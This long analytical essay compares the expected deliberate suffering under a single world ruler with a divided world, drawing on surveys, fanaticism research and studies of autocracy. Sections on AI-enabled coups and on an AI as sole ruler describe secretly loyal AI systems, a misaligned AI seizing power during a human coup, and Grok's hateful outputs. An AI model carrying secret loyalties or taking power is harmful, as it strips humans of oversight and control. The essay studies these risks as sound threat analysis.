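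Their toy model treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03, and even a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. In such a model, compromise can greatly lower the expected value. If rival powers bargain every factor to 0.5, the future is worth 0.03. If a single power has an even chance of getting all five factors right (1) or all five wrong (0), the expected value is 0.5, although each factor has the same average in both cases.

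Dividing power loses no expected value if each power shapes its own territory independently and value is proportional to resources, because the average is then the same under one power or many, as it is for suffering. Division lowers expected value only where the best futures need everyone to work toward the same goal, or where powers settle for a mixture that none of them values much. Moorhouse and MacAskill also allow that bargaining could go better, with trade letting most parties get most of what they care about.

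Two options from their paper show how judges can disagree. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of a pleasant "common-sense utopia" confined to the solar system, and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction, and a 10% chance of dystopia. Suppose a divided world gives the first odds and a single world power gives the second.

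One judge weighs happiness and suffering equally. She scores the near-best future at 1, dystopia at −1, and the common-sense utopia at 0.0001, because it uses so little of the universe. The divided world's expected score is about 0.05 and the single power's is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so she chooses the single power. A second judge counts only suffering. The divided world has negligible suffering and the single power has a 10% chance of dystopia, so he chooses the divided world. He would still choose it if he gave happiness some weight, as long as he counted dystopia as more than about 6.5 times as bad as the near-best future is good.

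Many people may be on his side of that line. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a pilot study in which 172 people said, on average, that they would create a new world only if it had about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. The populations in the question had at most 1,000 people, so the answers may not apply to galaxies. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding objects to the weighing itself because those who say happiness can outweigh suffering rarely explain in what sense it does.

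The first judge's choice depends on how good she thinks the common-sense utopia is, as well as on equal weights. If she thought it achieved 80% of the best possible value, the divided world would score 0.77 and she would choose it too. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much better the very best futures are than merely good ones.

A person who is unsure which moral view is right can't simply average the views' scores, because the result depends on how she puts them on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill tried several scales for three utilitarian views. When they assumed that all the views agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, the safety-focused option won easily. When they equalised the variance of each view's scores, it won narrowly. When they matched pairs of views wherever two seemed to agree on what was at stake, the upside-focused option came out well ahead.

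## Is a sole ruler likely to be crueller than the average actor?

The simple model gives every actor the same chance of being cruel, as if the ruler of the world were chosen by lot. In practice people compete for power, and the competition can favour cruel people or weed them out. But the heads of ten rival states also had to compete for their positions, so if competition generally favours ruthless people, p and p₁ both increase. The ratio p₁/p changes only if the last step, from one power among several to the only one, affects cruel contenders' chances differently from the earlier steps.

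### How many people want others to suffer?

The survey on eternal punishment reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a rough idea of how common cruel wishes are among ordinary people. Besides asking about creating hell, the researchers asked respondents whether they would, if they could, create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and whether the world should have such a system.

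As before, the strict figures count only people who agreed with a statement (at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 7) and also answered, on two check questions, that the most evil people should suffer "forever" and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it.

| Statement | US, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create a system of eternal pain | 7–11% | 16–23% |
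| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

Without the two checks, the figures are much higher. Between 18 and 20% of American and British respondents agreed that we should create hell, as did 51 to 57% in the other four countries. In Pakistan, agreement fell from 51% to 25% once the researchers also required the answer "forever", and to 10.5% once they required a proportion of at least 1%.

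They had already screened out people who failed an attention check or gave inconsistent answers, such as saying that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 40% deserves unbearable pain forever. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed. A more strictly screened sample of 748 people gave similar but slightly less punitive answers.

Comparisons between countries are shaky. The researchers recruited the main British and American samples through one online platform and the other four through another, and the two platforms attract different people. About 14% of Americans on the second platform were atheist or agnostic, compared with 39% on the first, and the lower figure is closer to what representative surveys find. Professional translators worked on the questions, but the meaning may still have shifted between languages. Respondents paid by the task tend to read fast, and some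 may have taken the question about hell as a chance to express disapproval of evil people.

The strict figures are therefore a poor estimate of p. Ticking a box on a survey is also much easier than running a torture system, though the researchers worry that AI could shrink this difference. If a sufficiently powerful AI system asked its owner what he wanted and then did it, carrying out a cruel wish might take no more effort than answering a survey. The figures also omit some cruel people, such as a sadist who doesn't care what his victims deserve, or a ruler who thinks ten years of torture is enough.

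### Fanatics among the people and among rulers

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines ideological fanatics as people who are absolutely certain about facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and are willing to use any means, including brutal violence. The most dangerous people have all three characteristics. A Nazi who held his beliefs tentatively might change his mind, someone without hatred has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but rejects violence does little damage. Strong moral conviction alone doesn't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

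The essay estimates that there are between 500 million and a billion fanatics in the world, or 6 to 12% of humanity. It mostly uses support for ideological violence as a proxy for fanaticism, often from surveys that are 10 to 20 years old, and acknowledges that the total depends on how strictly one defines a fanatic.

It counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by a fanatical ideology. Together they have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. If the two estimates are roughly comparable, fanatics are now rarer among rulers than in the general population, so the ordinary struggle for power seems to hold them back. But this can change quickly. At its peak, communism controlled states with over a third of humanity, and in the early 1940s Nazi Germany held most of Europe while Stalin ruled the Soviet Union. The chance that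 a ruler is cruel therefore depends heavily on the decade, and a sole ruler who took power in a bad decade might keep it permanently.

### Who reaches for supreme power?

Sadists and psychopaths are a separate worry from fanatics. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call a person malevolent if they have very high levels of at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance and a craving for admiration), psychopathy (callousness without guilt) and sadism. They argue that such people often rise to power, because people with these traits tend to be obsessed with power or fame and the traits may help them get it. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. They add that malevolent people might be overrepresented among business, military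 and political leaders.

The evidence is weaker than the list of names suggests. As Althaus and Baumann concede, historians and journalists probably notice more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and miss them in leaders who did more good. Most research on psychopaths uses prison inmates, which leaves out those who were never caught. A clever psychopath with good self-control will hide his character and can easily lie his way through the usual interviews and questionnaires. So nobody can yet reliably measure how malevolent leaders are or screen candidates for high office.

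Althaus and Baumann also list people who rose within fairly autocratic regimes and governed comparatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Juan Carlos I of Spain, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev. Few of them had to seize power. An emperor adopted Marcus Aurelius as his heir, Franco picked Juan Carlos as his successor, and Gorbachev climbed through the Communist Party.

The four traits also differ in what a person would do after winning. A Machiavellian may torture opponents to keep his position, but he has less reason to do so once nobody can threaten him. A narcissist wants admiration, which he might get more easily from people who are well off. A sadist still wants victims after total victory, and so does a fanatic who believes that his enemies deserve to suffer. A struggle that favours ambitious manipulators could therefore produce a sole ruler who is unpleasant in many ways but not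 much more likely than the average actor to cause torture on a vast scale.

The essay's main evidence about fanatics is how they have come to power. Most did so through a violent coup or revolution, as Lenin and Mao did. Hitler is the best-known exception, but he first tried a coup in 1923. Fanatics have a motive to seize power by force that others often lack, since they see compromise as betrayal and are certain that their victory will redeem the world. They can also be better at seizing it, because some of their followers will die for the cause and they have no scruples about terror.

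Most successful fanatics took power by force, but it doesn't follow that most people who take power by force are fanatics. Ambitious officers with little or no ideology have led plenty of coups. The essay similarly concedes that fanatics and malevolent people "might only be somewhat more likely to attempt coups", but its main concern is how much worse they would be once in power.

A reader of the essay objected that conquest needs no ideology. The Mongols, he wrote, wanted an empire and did not consider their enemies evil, and the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The reply was that a pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and, unlike a fanatic, will trade and compromise. If both are right, winning a world empire by war would cause enormous suffering, but the emperor might, like Genghis Khan, treat terror as a method of conquest and have little use for it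 afterwards.

### Coups without followers

Anyone who seizes a country today needs the help of many people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that even dictators now rely on soldiers for force and on civil servants to run the state, but that AI systems which surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking could change this. In the report's scenarios, a leader could replace both groups with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, such as autonomous military robots, and hand them over to an army that doesn't know about their loyalty. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

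Replacing human followers with AI would change the kind of person who succeeds in taking power, though it is not obvious in which direction. A cruel leader today has to find enough people willing to carry out his orders, so a sadist whom nobody would follow has no chance of ruling a country. He would have a chance if machines did the work. On the other hand, fanatics would lose one of their main advantages, their devoted followers, because an AI workforce would be just as obedient to a plotter who inspires nobody. According to the essay on fanaticism, AI could also make coups possible with little bloodshed, which would tempt people whom the prospect of violence now puts off. The larger the pool of potential plotters, the closer the winner should be to an average person.

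But Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, rather than average people, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. If malevolent people are overrepresented in those jobs, as Althaus and Baumann suspect, then p₁ depends mostly on how such posts are filled now. A head of state has already been through the same selection as the rulers of a divided world, so his becoming sole ruler would not by itself raise the ratio. The head of a company has been through a different selection, in which voters have no part.

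Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy the AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. Buying from several providers works much like requiring two officials to approve each act of persecution, because a plotter would need control over several sets of machines, each built by people who had no part in his plan.

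A coup may also fail to give power to the person who started it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* thought that a human attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI system, one with goals its makers didn't intend, to take power. The plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and he can't easily use other people to control them while they do it. The more reckless plotters are, the more often a misaligned AI will end up as the ruler.

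### What holds fanatics back

Fanatics also have handicaps. They make poor allies, because they see rival creeds as enemies and moderates as weak or corrupt. Their certainty leads them into disastrous decisions, such as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which brought a reluctant United States into the war. Talented people flee them. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists and rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which partly explains why its nuclear programme failed. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, these handicaps add up over time, so fanatics do worse the longer it takes to build an AI system that could give its owner lasting supremacy.

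These handicaps are real, but fanatical regimes have found ways around them. The Soviet Union kept its weapons designers largely free of ideology and stayed a superpower for decades despite a very inefficient economy. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years despite their opposed ideologies. Regimes can also steal technology they can't invent, so a fanatical state could get an open society's best AI system without being open itself.

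How much the handicaps matter depends on the route to sole power. A world order formed by treaty has to attract many partners, which is what fanatics are worst at. Once such an order exists they would probably be a minority in it and so unable to get their worst wishes adopted, though the essay notes that they might still use their votes to bargain for harmful concessions. (Totalitarians might also capture such a government later, but that is a risk for the institution and says little about its founders.)

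Elections favour people with broad appeal, though not reliably. In Germany the Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933. The essay suggests that proportional representation gives politicians a reason to avoid demonising other parties, since they will need some of those parties as coalition partners, but the Weimar Republic collapsed despite having this system.

A commercial lead, in which one company's AI systems outgrow everyone else's, rewards technical skill and a willingness to face facts. Fanatics tend to lack that willingness, but a narcissist who is good at business would not be screened out. The company's founder might never have wanted to rule anyone, and nobody would have assessed whether he was fit to.

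### An AI system as sole ruler

The usual example of a misaligned system is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It might kill everyone, but it would gain nothing from their suffering. In the model, such a ruler causes no deliberate suffering, so it lowers p₁. If half the paths to a single power end with an indifferent machine, p₁ is half of what it would be if a human always won. A lower p₁ does not make this a good outcome, because the model scores human extinction the same as a world at peace. An indifferent machine might also create and exploit digital minds that suffer, if that were efficient, and the model would not count their suffering because it would be incidental.

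*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* concludes that the worst futures may come from AI systems that do exactly what their owners want. Suppose that in 2040 the leader of a theocracy, who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands, obtains a superintelligent system that obeys him. If it carries out his present wishes, the result depends entirely on him, and p₁ is the chance that such a person is the first to obtain such a system.

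Some theorists hope to avoid this by building systems that act on what a person would want if he knew more and had thought longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested that terrorists might need so much humility to build an aligned superintelligence that they would see the case for building such a system. If so, the difficulty of the task would select against fanatics. The essay argues that they could steal or adapt the technology without acquiring the humility. It also argues that reflection probably would not change a fanatic much, because the person he wishes he were may be more devout and unyielding. A system that served the theocrat might keep him from discovering that his life's work was a series of atrocities, and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

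Aligning a system with fixed principles instead of a person's wishes still leaves the problem of who picks the principles. Reasonable people might pick good ones, but a fanatic could choose a holy book or *Mein Kampf*.

An AI could also acquire cruel aims without anyone choosing them. Today's AI systems are first trained on trillions of words written by people, and this stage seems to shape their character in ways that are hard to undo. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced extreme antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler". This is evidence that training can make a system talk hatefully, but it doesn't show that Grok wanted anyone to suffer.

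The essay also describes a machine so eager to please that it builds a hell unprompted, because its owner's scriptures describe one and he expects to see it from paradise. That scenario is very speculative, but the underlying point that a misaligned system's goals can be anything from benevolent to vicious is more solid. In the essay's comparison, a universe full of misaligned "super-Buddhas" would contain far less suffering than one full of "super-Stalins". The case for indifference is strongest for a machine whose goals have nothing to do with people, and weaker for one that has learned from us what hatred and punishment are.

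### How much selection is enough?

Rearranged, the fuller comparison from earlier has a sole ruler causing more expected deliberate suffering than n equal powers when

**p₁/p > n · g(1/n) · (1 − a) + T/p**

As before, g is the curve relating power to suffering, a is the share prevented or escaped, and T is the suffering from threats. The table gives the break-even ratio for ten powers, with p = 1%. In the last column, T is one percentage point, which is as much suffering as a sole ruler would cause on average if he were no crueller than anyone else.

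| How suffering grows with a cruel ruler's share x | No prevention, no threats | 30% prevented | 30% prevented, plus threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share is enough for the full amount | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| √x | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| x | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| x² | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

Suppose a cruel contender is k times as likely to win supreme power as a humane one. Then p₁ = kp/(kp + 1 − p). If "somewhat more likely" means k = 1.5, the ratio p₁/p is about 1.5. That is enough to make a sole ruler the worse option when suffering is proportional to power and threats are rare, but not when the curve is as flat as √x. The ratio has to exceed 10 to outweigh every other term in the table. That takes k = 11, which would give the sole ruler a one-in-ten chance of being cruel.

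The more common cruelty is, the less selection can raise p₁ above p, because p₁ can't exceed 100%. If p were in the range of the strict survey answers about creating hell, 11 to 25%, the ratio could be at most about 9 at p = 11% and 4 at p = 25%. Selection could not then make a sole ruler worse than ten rulers if each cruel ruler would cause the full amount of suffering with any share.

The mix of routes to sole power matters as much as any one route. Suppose that cruel people are five times as likely as humane ones to win sole power by force, and half as likely to get it by treaty, election or commercial success. With p = 1%, a ruler who took power by force has a 4.8% chance of being cruel, and one who got it another way has a 0.5% chance. Overall, a sole ruler is then more likely to be cruel than the average actor if more than about one sole ruler in nine takes power by force. These inputs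 are guesses, but they suggest that a fairly small risk of a violent takeover can cancel the benefit of gentler routes.

A single ratio also doesn't show which kinds of cruel people are more likely to win the struggle. In the earlier example, there are nine sadists, with a thousand victims each, for every zealot with a million, and ten rulers torture about 1,028 people on average. If the struggle for supremacy triples the zealots' chances and leaves the sadists' unchanged, the chance of a cruel sole ruler rises only from 1% to 1.2%, but the expected number of victims rises from 1,009 to 3,009. A treaty that kept out two-thirds of the zealots but no sadists would lower p₁ only to 0.93% and cut the expected number of victims to about 340.

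## Has concentrated rule produced more extreme outcomes in both directions?

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so we can't compare a singleton with a divided world. The nearest evidence comes from countries, where one person sometimes holds nearly all the power and sometimes shares it with parties, courts and voters. If unchecked power makes outcomes more extreme, dictatorships should differ from one another more than democracies do, with some doing much better and others much worse.

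National dictatorships may understate how far a sole world ruler could go, because a dictator has neighbours who may restrain him and a world ruler would have none. They may also overstate it, since many of the people dictators killed died in wars against other states. Countries don't get dictators at random, and poor or divided ones might have had erratic histories under any government. Most of the available numbers measure economic growth or deaths rather than deliberate suffering.

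### When a leader dies

Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after a change of leader doesn't show that the leader made the difference. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since such deaths come at more or less random times. Among the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data. They compared average growth in income per person in the five years before each death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death, and tested whether the differences were larger than the same countries' changes in growth at other times.

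The average change in economic growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero because the improvements and deteriorations cancelled out, but the variance of the changes was 31% larger than chance alone would produce. Jones and Olken calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than roughly five in six leaders) adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

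The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats, the variance was 62% larger than chance would produce, and a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality corresponded to 2.1 percentage points of growth. Among the 22 democratic leaders, the variance was no larger than chance would produce. The effect was especially strong for nine autocrats who governed without political parties, and Jones and Olken could not detect it for fifteen who governed with them.

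China's income per person grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. In Mozambique, income shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Jones and Olken conclude that democracy might prevent disasters like Machel's but might also have held back the successful policies of Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping in China.

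This is the best-designed evidence for the idea that unchecked rulers widen the range of outcomes, but the groups are small. A clear effect in one group and none in the other also does not prove that the two differ. In addition, the method compares each leader only with his successor. If a ruling party always picks similar leaders, growth won't change when one dies, however much power he had. The contrast between autocrats with and without parties may therefore partly reflect how similar their successors were.

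Jones and Olken also looked for changes in wars and civil conflicts after leaders died and found none. Serious conflicts are rare, so 57 deaths may be too few to reveal an effect. Their study therefore leaves open whether individual autocrats make as much difference to violence as they do to growth.

### Do autocracies vary more?

Several economists have compared how much growth rates vary under autocracy and democracy. Dani Rodrik called autocracy a "risky gamble". *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, a study of more than 180 political units with data going back to 1789, finds that growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy, both between countries and within them, in the short and the long term.

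A wider spread of outcomes under autocracy need not come from the rulers. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to isolate the rulers' contribution. If leaders matter, growth in two years under the same leader should be more alike than growth in two years under different leaders of the same country. Using data on about 1,100 leaders between 1951 and 2014, they estimate that the standard deviation of leaders' effect on annual growth is 1.35 percentage points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies. The gap is in the same direction as the one Jones and Olken found, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

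Easterly and Pennings treat yearly swings in growth as noise when neither the leader nor the country's long-run trend explains them. The standard deviation of this noise is 5.0 points in autocracies and 2.6 in democracies. Their figures imply that differences between leaders make up only about 4% of the extra variance in autocracies' annual growth compared with democracies'. Over ten-year averages, where much of the noise cancels out, the share is about a quarter.

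Some of this noise comes from commodity prices, bad luck and errors in the data, but some may come from concentrated power itself. If a dictator launches a ruinous campaign and drops it three years later, the collapse and the recovery both happen under him, so the method counts most of the swing as noise. The estimate for autocrats may therefore be too low.

Easterly and Pennings also ask which leaders were good or bad for growth. Of 646 who served at least three years, they could distinguish only 44 from an average leader. Democratic leaders made up 27% of the 646 and 36% of the 44, so autocrats did not dominate the extremes. Lee Kuan Yew is among the clear successes, and Idi Amin and Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for three decades, are among the clear failures. Deng is not among the 44, partly because China's growth was very noisy and partly because it was also high under most other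 Chinese leaders. A dictator with a strong growth record may well have been lucky rather than skilled.

Some of the successes may also be exaggerated. Easterly and Pennings cite a study that checked official growth figures against the brightness of lights at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth.

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, find that concentrating power can lower the average outcome as well as widen the spread. They separate personalist autocracies, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, in which a party, a legislature or the army as a body limits the ruler. Their data cover 176 countries from 1961 to 2010.

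| Type of government | Average growth per year | Spread of growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 2.4% | Narrowest |
| Institutionalised autocracy | 2.31% | Much wider |
| Personalist autocracy | 1.37% | Much wider |

To check that the gap did not simply reflect which countries have which governments, Blattman and colleagues compared countries with their own past, adjusting for worldwide shocks and for income in the previous four years. They repeated this with eight classifications of autocracies and six measures of personalism. Not every classification showed autocracies growing more slowly than democracies, but in those that did, the shortfall was in the personalist regimes. The researchers suggest that investors may fear confiscation, that subordinates may be afraid to bring bad news, and that a ruler who depends on few supporters has less reason to pay for schools and roads. A shortfall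 of one percentage point a year compounds to a 64% difference in income over fifty years.

The same research makes the famous successes look less like products of unchecked power. Blattman and colleagues class Singapore under Lee's party as an institutionalised autocracy and argue that China, Singapore and Thailand all had some institutional limits on the ruler during their boom decades. Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, model why such limits help. In their model, an autocracy governs well when the group whose support the leader needs can remove him for bad performance, which it will do only if its own power doesn't depend on his staying. A sole world ruler whom nobody could remove would resemble the personalist cases more than Singapore.

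### One empire and many kingdoms

China and Europe can be compared as whole regions, which is closer in scale to comparing worlds. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) compares China's agricultural heartland with western Europe, which is nearly the same size. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled the land from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea for 1,008 years. After the fall of Rome, no empire united a large part of Europe for more than a few decades. Europe had 37 independent states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300.

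Ko and colleagues explain the difference by where attacks came from. China faced one severe threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe. Small states could not defend themselves against it alone, so they were under constant pressure to unite. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, and an army well placed to guard one frontier left the others exposed, so several centres of power could defend the continent better than one. The data fit this explanation, as each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability that China was united.

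A united China did not have to pay for armies to defend its regions from each other, so taxes were lower than in Europe and the population grew faster in peacetime. But when that state failed, the whole region suffered. European states fought each other constantly, but when one was ruined, the others usually survived.

Before 1750, five wars in China and only two in Europe killed more than five million people each. The Chinese wars include the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, the Mongol invasions, and the Manchu conquest of the seventeenth century. In each, an empire collapsed or nearly did. In Europe, only the Thirty Years War compares with the worst of them.

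Of all the historical evidence, this comes closest to the pattern the variance argument predicts, because unity brought both longer spells of peace and worse disasters. But Ko and colleagues call the death tolls highly speculative and rely only on their order of magnitude. Seven wars are also a very small sample, and a war can reach five million deaths more easily in a populous empire than in a small kingdom.

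More importantly, disease and hunger caused most of the deaths, so much of this suffering was incidental rather than deliberate. The nomads' part in the collapses is also hard to apply to a singleton, which would have no outsiders strong enough to threaten it. The risk that applies best is a breakdown from within, as when An Lushan, one of the empire's own generals, rebelled.

### Mass killing since 1800

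Mass killing is much closer to deliberate suffering than growth is. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in total. Ten of the events account for 181 million deaths, or 68%. The paper also sorts the deaths by the type of regime responsible. Authoritarian regimes, as the paper defines them, concentrate power in one leader or party but tolerate some private independence. Totalitarian regimes also impose an ideology on everyone and abolish almost all private life.

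| Regime responsible | Deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian | 76 million | 30% |
| Democratic | not stated | under 3% |

(The shares imply a total of about 253 million, slightly less than the whole list's total.) Groups that were not governments account for the rest.

The list covers only intentional killing, not pandemics or accidental famines. The essay argues that intentional deaths reveal what the killers wanted, and that what powerful people want will matter more as technology gives them more control over events. Counting only intentional deaths suits a question about deliberate suffering. But when a government causes a famine through its policies and then lets it continue, it is hard to say whether the deaths were intentional. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward was one of the deadliest in history, so how such cases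 are classified can change the totals substantially.

Democracies governed only a small part of humanity for most of the period since 1800, which explains some of their low share of the deaths. But totalitarian regimes were also uncommon. The clearest examples, such as Nazi Germany in wartime and the Soviet Union under Stalin, lasted a few decades at most, so their duration and population can hardly explain 60% of the deaths.

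The essay's classifications are a more serious source of doubt. The essay acknowledges that it wasn't written by historians and that many of the classifications are uncertain. The regimes were also classified with knowledge of how many people each had killed, which makes it easier to see total control in a state that murdered millions.

Readers of the essay objected that it is too lenient on democracies. One cited the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, in which between 500,000 and a million people died, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. One author replied that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but attributed the killings largely to fanatical anti-communism. If a count includes these deaths only under the government that carried out the killings, none appear under the democracies that helped. Another reader suggested that people in the British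 Empire had used liberal ideas to justify doing nothing about major famines. A list restricted to intentional killing leaves out such deaths.

Slavery is the largest omission. The essay puts deaths from the Atlantic slave trade and from the Arab and Islamic slave trade at over 15 million each, but most of them occurred before 1800. Adding both in full would still leave totalitarian regimes responsible for about 54% of the deaths. An earlier starting date would also bring in older atrocities, and the resulting shares are hard to guess. The Atlantic trade counts against the view that dispersed power brings safety, because merchants from several rival countries ran it for centuries.

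These cases matter less if the claim is about power over the victims rather than a country's constitution. Colonial subjects and slaves had no vote, and usually no court that would protect them, so their rulers had close to absolute power over them even when those rulers answered to a parliament at home. King Leopold II is the clearest example. He was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but nobody could overrule him in the Congo Free State, which he ran as a personal possession. The atrocities there are among the ten largest on the list.

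### Does concentration cause the killing?

Concentrated power and mass killing are strongly linked, but the figures don't show how much of the killing the concentration caused. Fanatics account for 174 million of the deaths on the list, and 138 million of those occurred under totalitarian regimes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the fanaticism usually came first. Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their ideologies years before they took power, and they built totalitarian states because someone who believes much of humanity deserves extermination can't consistently give those people votes and legal rights.

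If so, some of the deaths attributed in the table to a type of regime are really due to a type of person. In the simple model, a high chance of a cruel ruler and a high concentration of power tend to occur together, and the data can't fully separate their effects. But concentration clearly had some effect of its own. Hitler's views were much the same in 1942 as when he published them in 1925, but by 1942 he had power over far more people.

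Rivalry between states also contributed. The First World War is one of the ten largest events on the list, and the essay attributes it mainly to geopolitical competition. It also splits the Second World War into three entries. A world with a single government would not have had wars between great powers, although it might have had civil wars. So the record of mass killing reflects both the harm concentrated power does to the people under it and the harm divided power does to everyone.

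Death tolls are also an incomplete measure of cruelty. North Korea has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, in the essay's words, but most of its 26 million people live in misery, and the state runs prison camps where torture is standard practice. A ruler who wanted his victims to suffer for as long as possible would keep them alive, so a list of mass killings would miss much of what he did.

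### How good is the good end?

The two Koreas illustrate both ends of the range. For decades, people who spoke the same language lived under concentrated power on both sides of the border, with very different results. South Korea is now more than twenty times richer than the North, and two of the autocrats who governed it, Park Chung Hee and Chun Doo-hwan, are among the 26 leaders whom Easterly and Pennings identify as clearly good for growth. Park and Chun also imprisoned and tortured opponents, so South Korea is a poor example of humane dictatorship.

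Economic growth is generally poor evidence for the good extreme, because an economy can grow fast under rulers who are not humane. Easterly and Pennings remark that many of the "great men" of history are almost as famous for tyranny as for their economic achievements. Even on prosperity alone, the record gives little support to the idea that unchecked power produces the best results. The leader with the largest positive estimated effect on growth is Seretse Khama of Botswana, which has held multi-party elections since independence. Easterly and Pennings group Botswana with the autocracies only because their standard for an established democracy is strict.

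Within one country, a kind dictator also has little room to do better than a democracy. He can achieve the best possible result, which is no torture and no massacres, but a democracy can come close to that. A cruel dictator, however, can do enormously worse than almost any democracy. Concentrating power within countries therefore makes the worst outcomes much worse and the best only slightly better, which would raise both the average amount of deliberate suffering and its spread.

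A humane singleton would have far more room to improve on a divided world, but no country could have demonstrated that. The long peaceful periods of united China are the nearest thing to evidence, and they show at most that one government over a large region can reduce fighting between its parts. They don't show whether such a government would protect people from cruelty, including cruelty by its own officials.

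## Could totalitarians capture a world government and keep it?

Even if a world government began as the democracy its proponents usually have in mind, and its founders had good character, totalitarians might later take it over. With no other country left to oppose them, they might never lose control of it.

### Kant on a universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), argued that having separate states, though they are always in danger of war unless they join a federation, is still better than having one power absorb the rest into a universal monarchy. He thought that laws weaken as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism", destroy the beginnings of good, and finally collapse into anarchy.

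Kant also explained why a good ruler is no safeguard. Marcus Aurelius governed Rome well, but he let Commodus succeed him even though people knew early enough that Commodus was unfit. Kant wrote that this could never have happened under a good constitution.

Kant did not reject every kind of world authority. He thought states ought in theory to join a growing world republic, but that in practice they refuse and have to settle for an alliance against war. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (Kleingeld, 2004) connects the passage about despotism with a state of states imposed by force. On that reading, Kant objected to an empire, and his objection might not apply to a union that its members join freely.

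Kant expected the despotism to collapse into anarchy, because he thought a government couldn't enforce its laws over great distances. Anarchy is grim, but the collapse would at least give people another chance. Distance limits governments much less now than in Kant's day, when an order from Europe took months to reach India by ship.

### Why totalitarian regimes softened

The economist Bryan Caplan describes his fear of a lasting world tyranny in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky, and concludes that they could have lasted much longer.

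Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did, if his foreign policy had been less aggressive.

Stalin's and Mao's regimes changed when someone else took over. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state, but he killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. Other leading Communists later removed Khrushchev and suppressed discussion of the Party's "mistakes". As they aged, though, they had more and more trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and in 1985 they appointed the 54-year-old Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of his control. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle after Mao's death in 1976. He kept the dictatorship but gave up most of its ideological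 control over daily life.

Caplan argues that these systems ended because their new leaders were no longer willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to preserve them, though they could have. He rejects the common view that the systems ended because they didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

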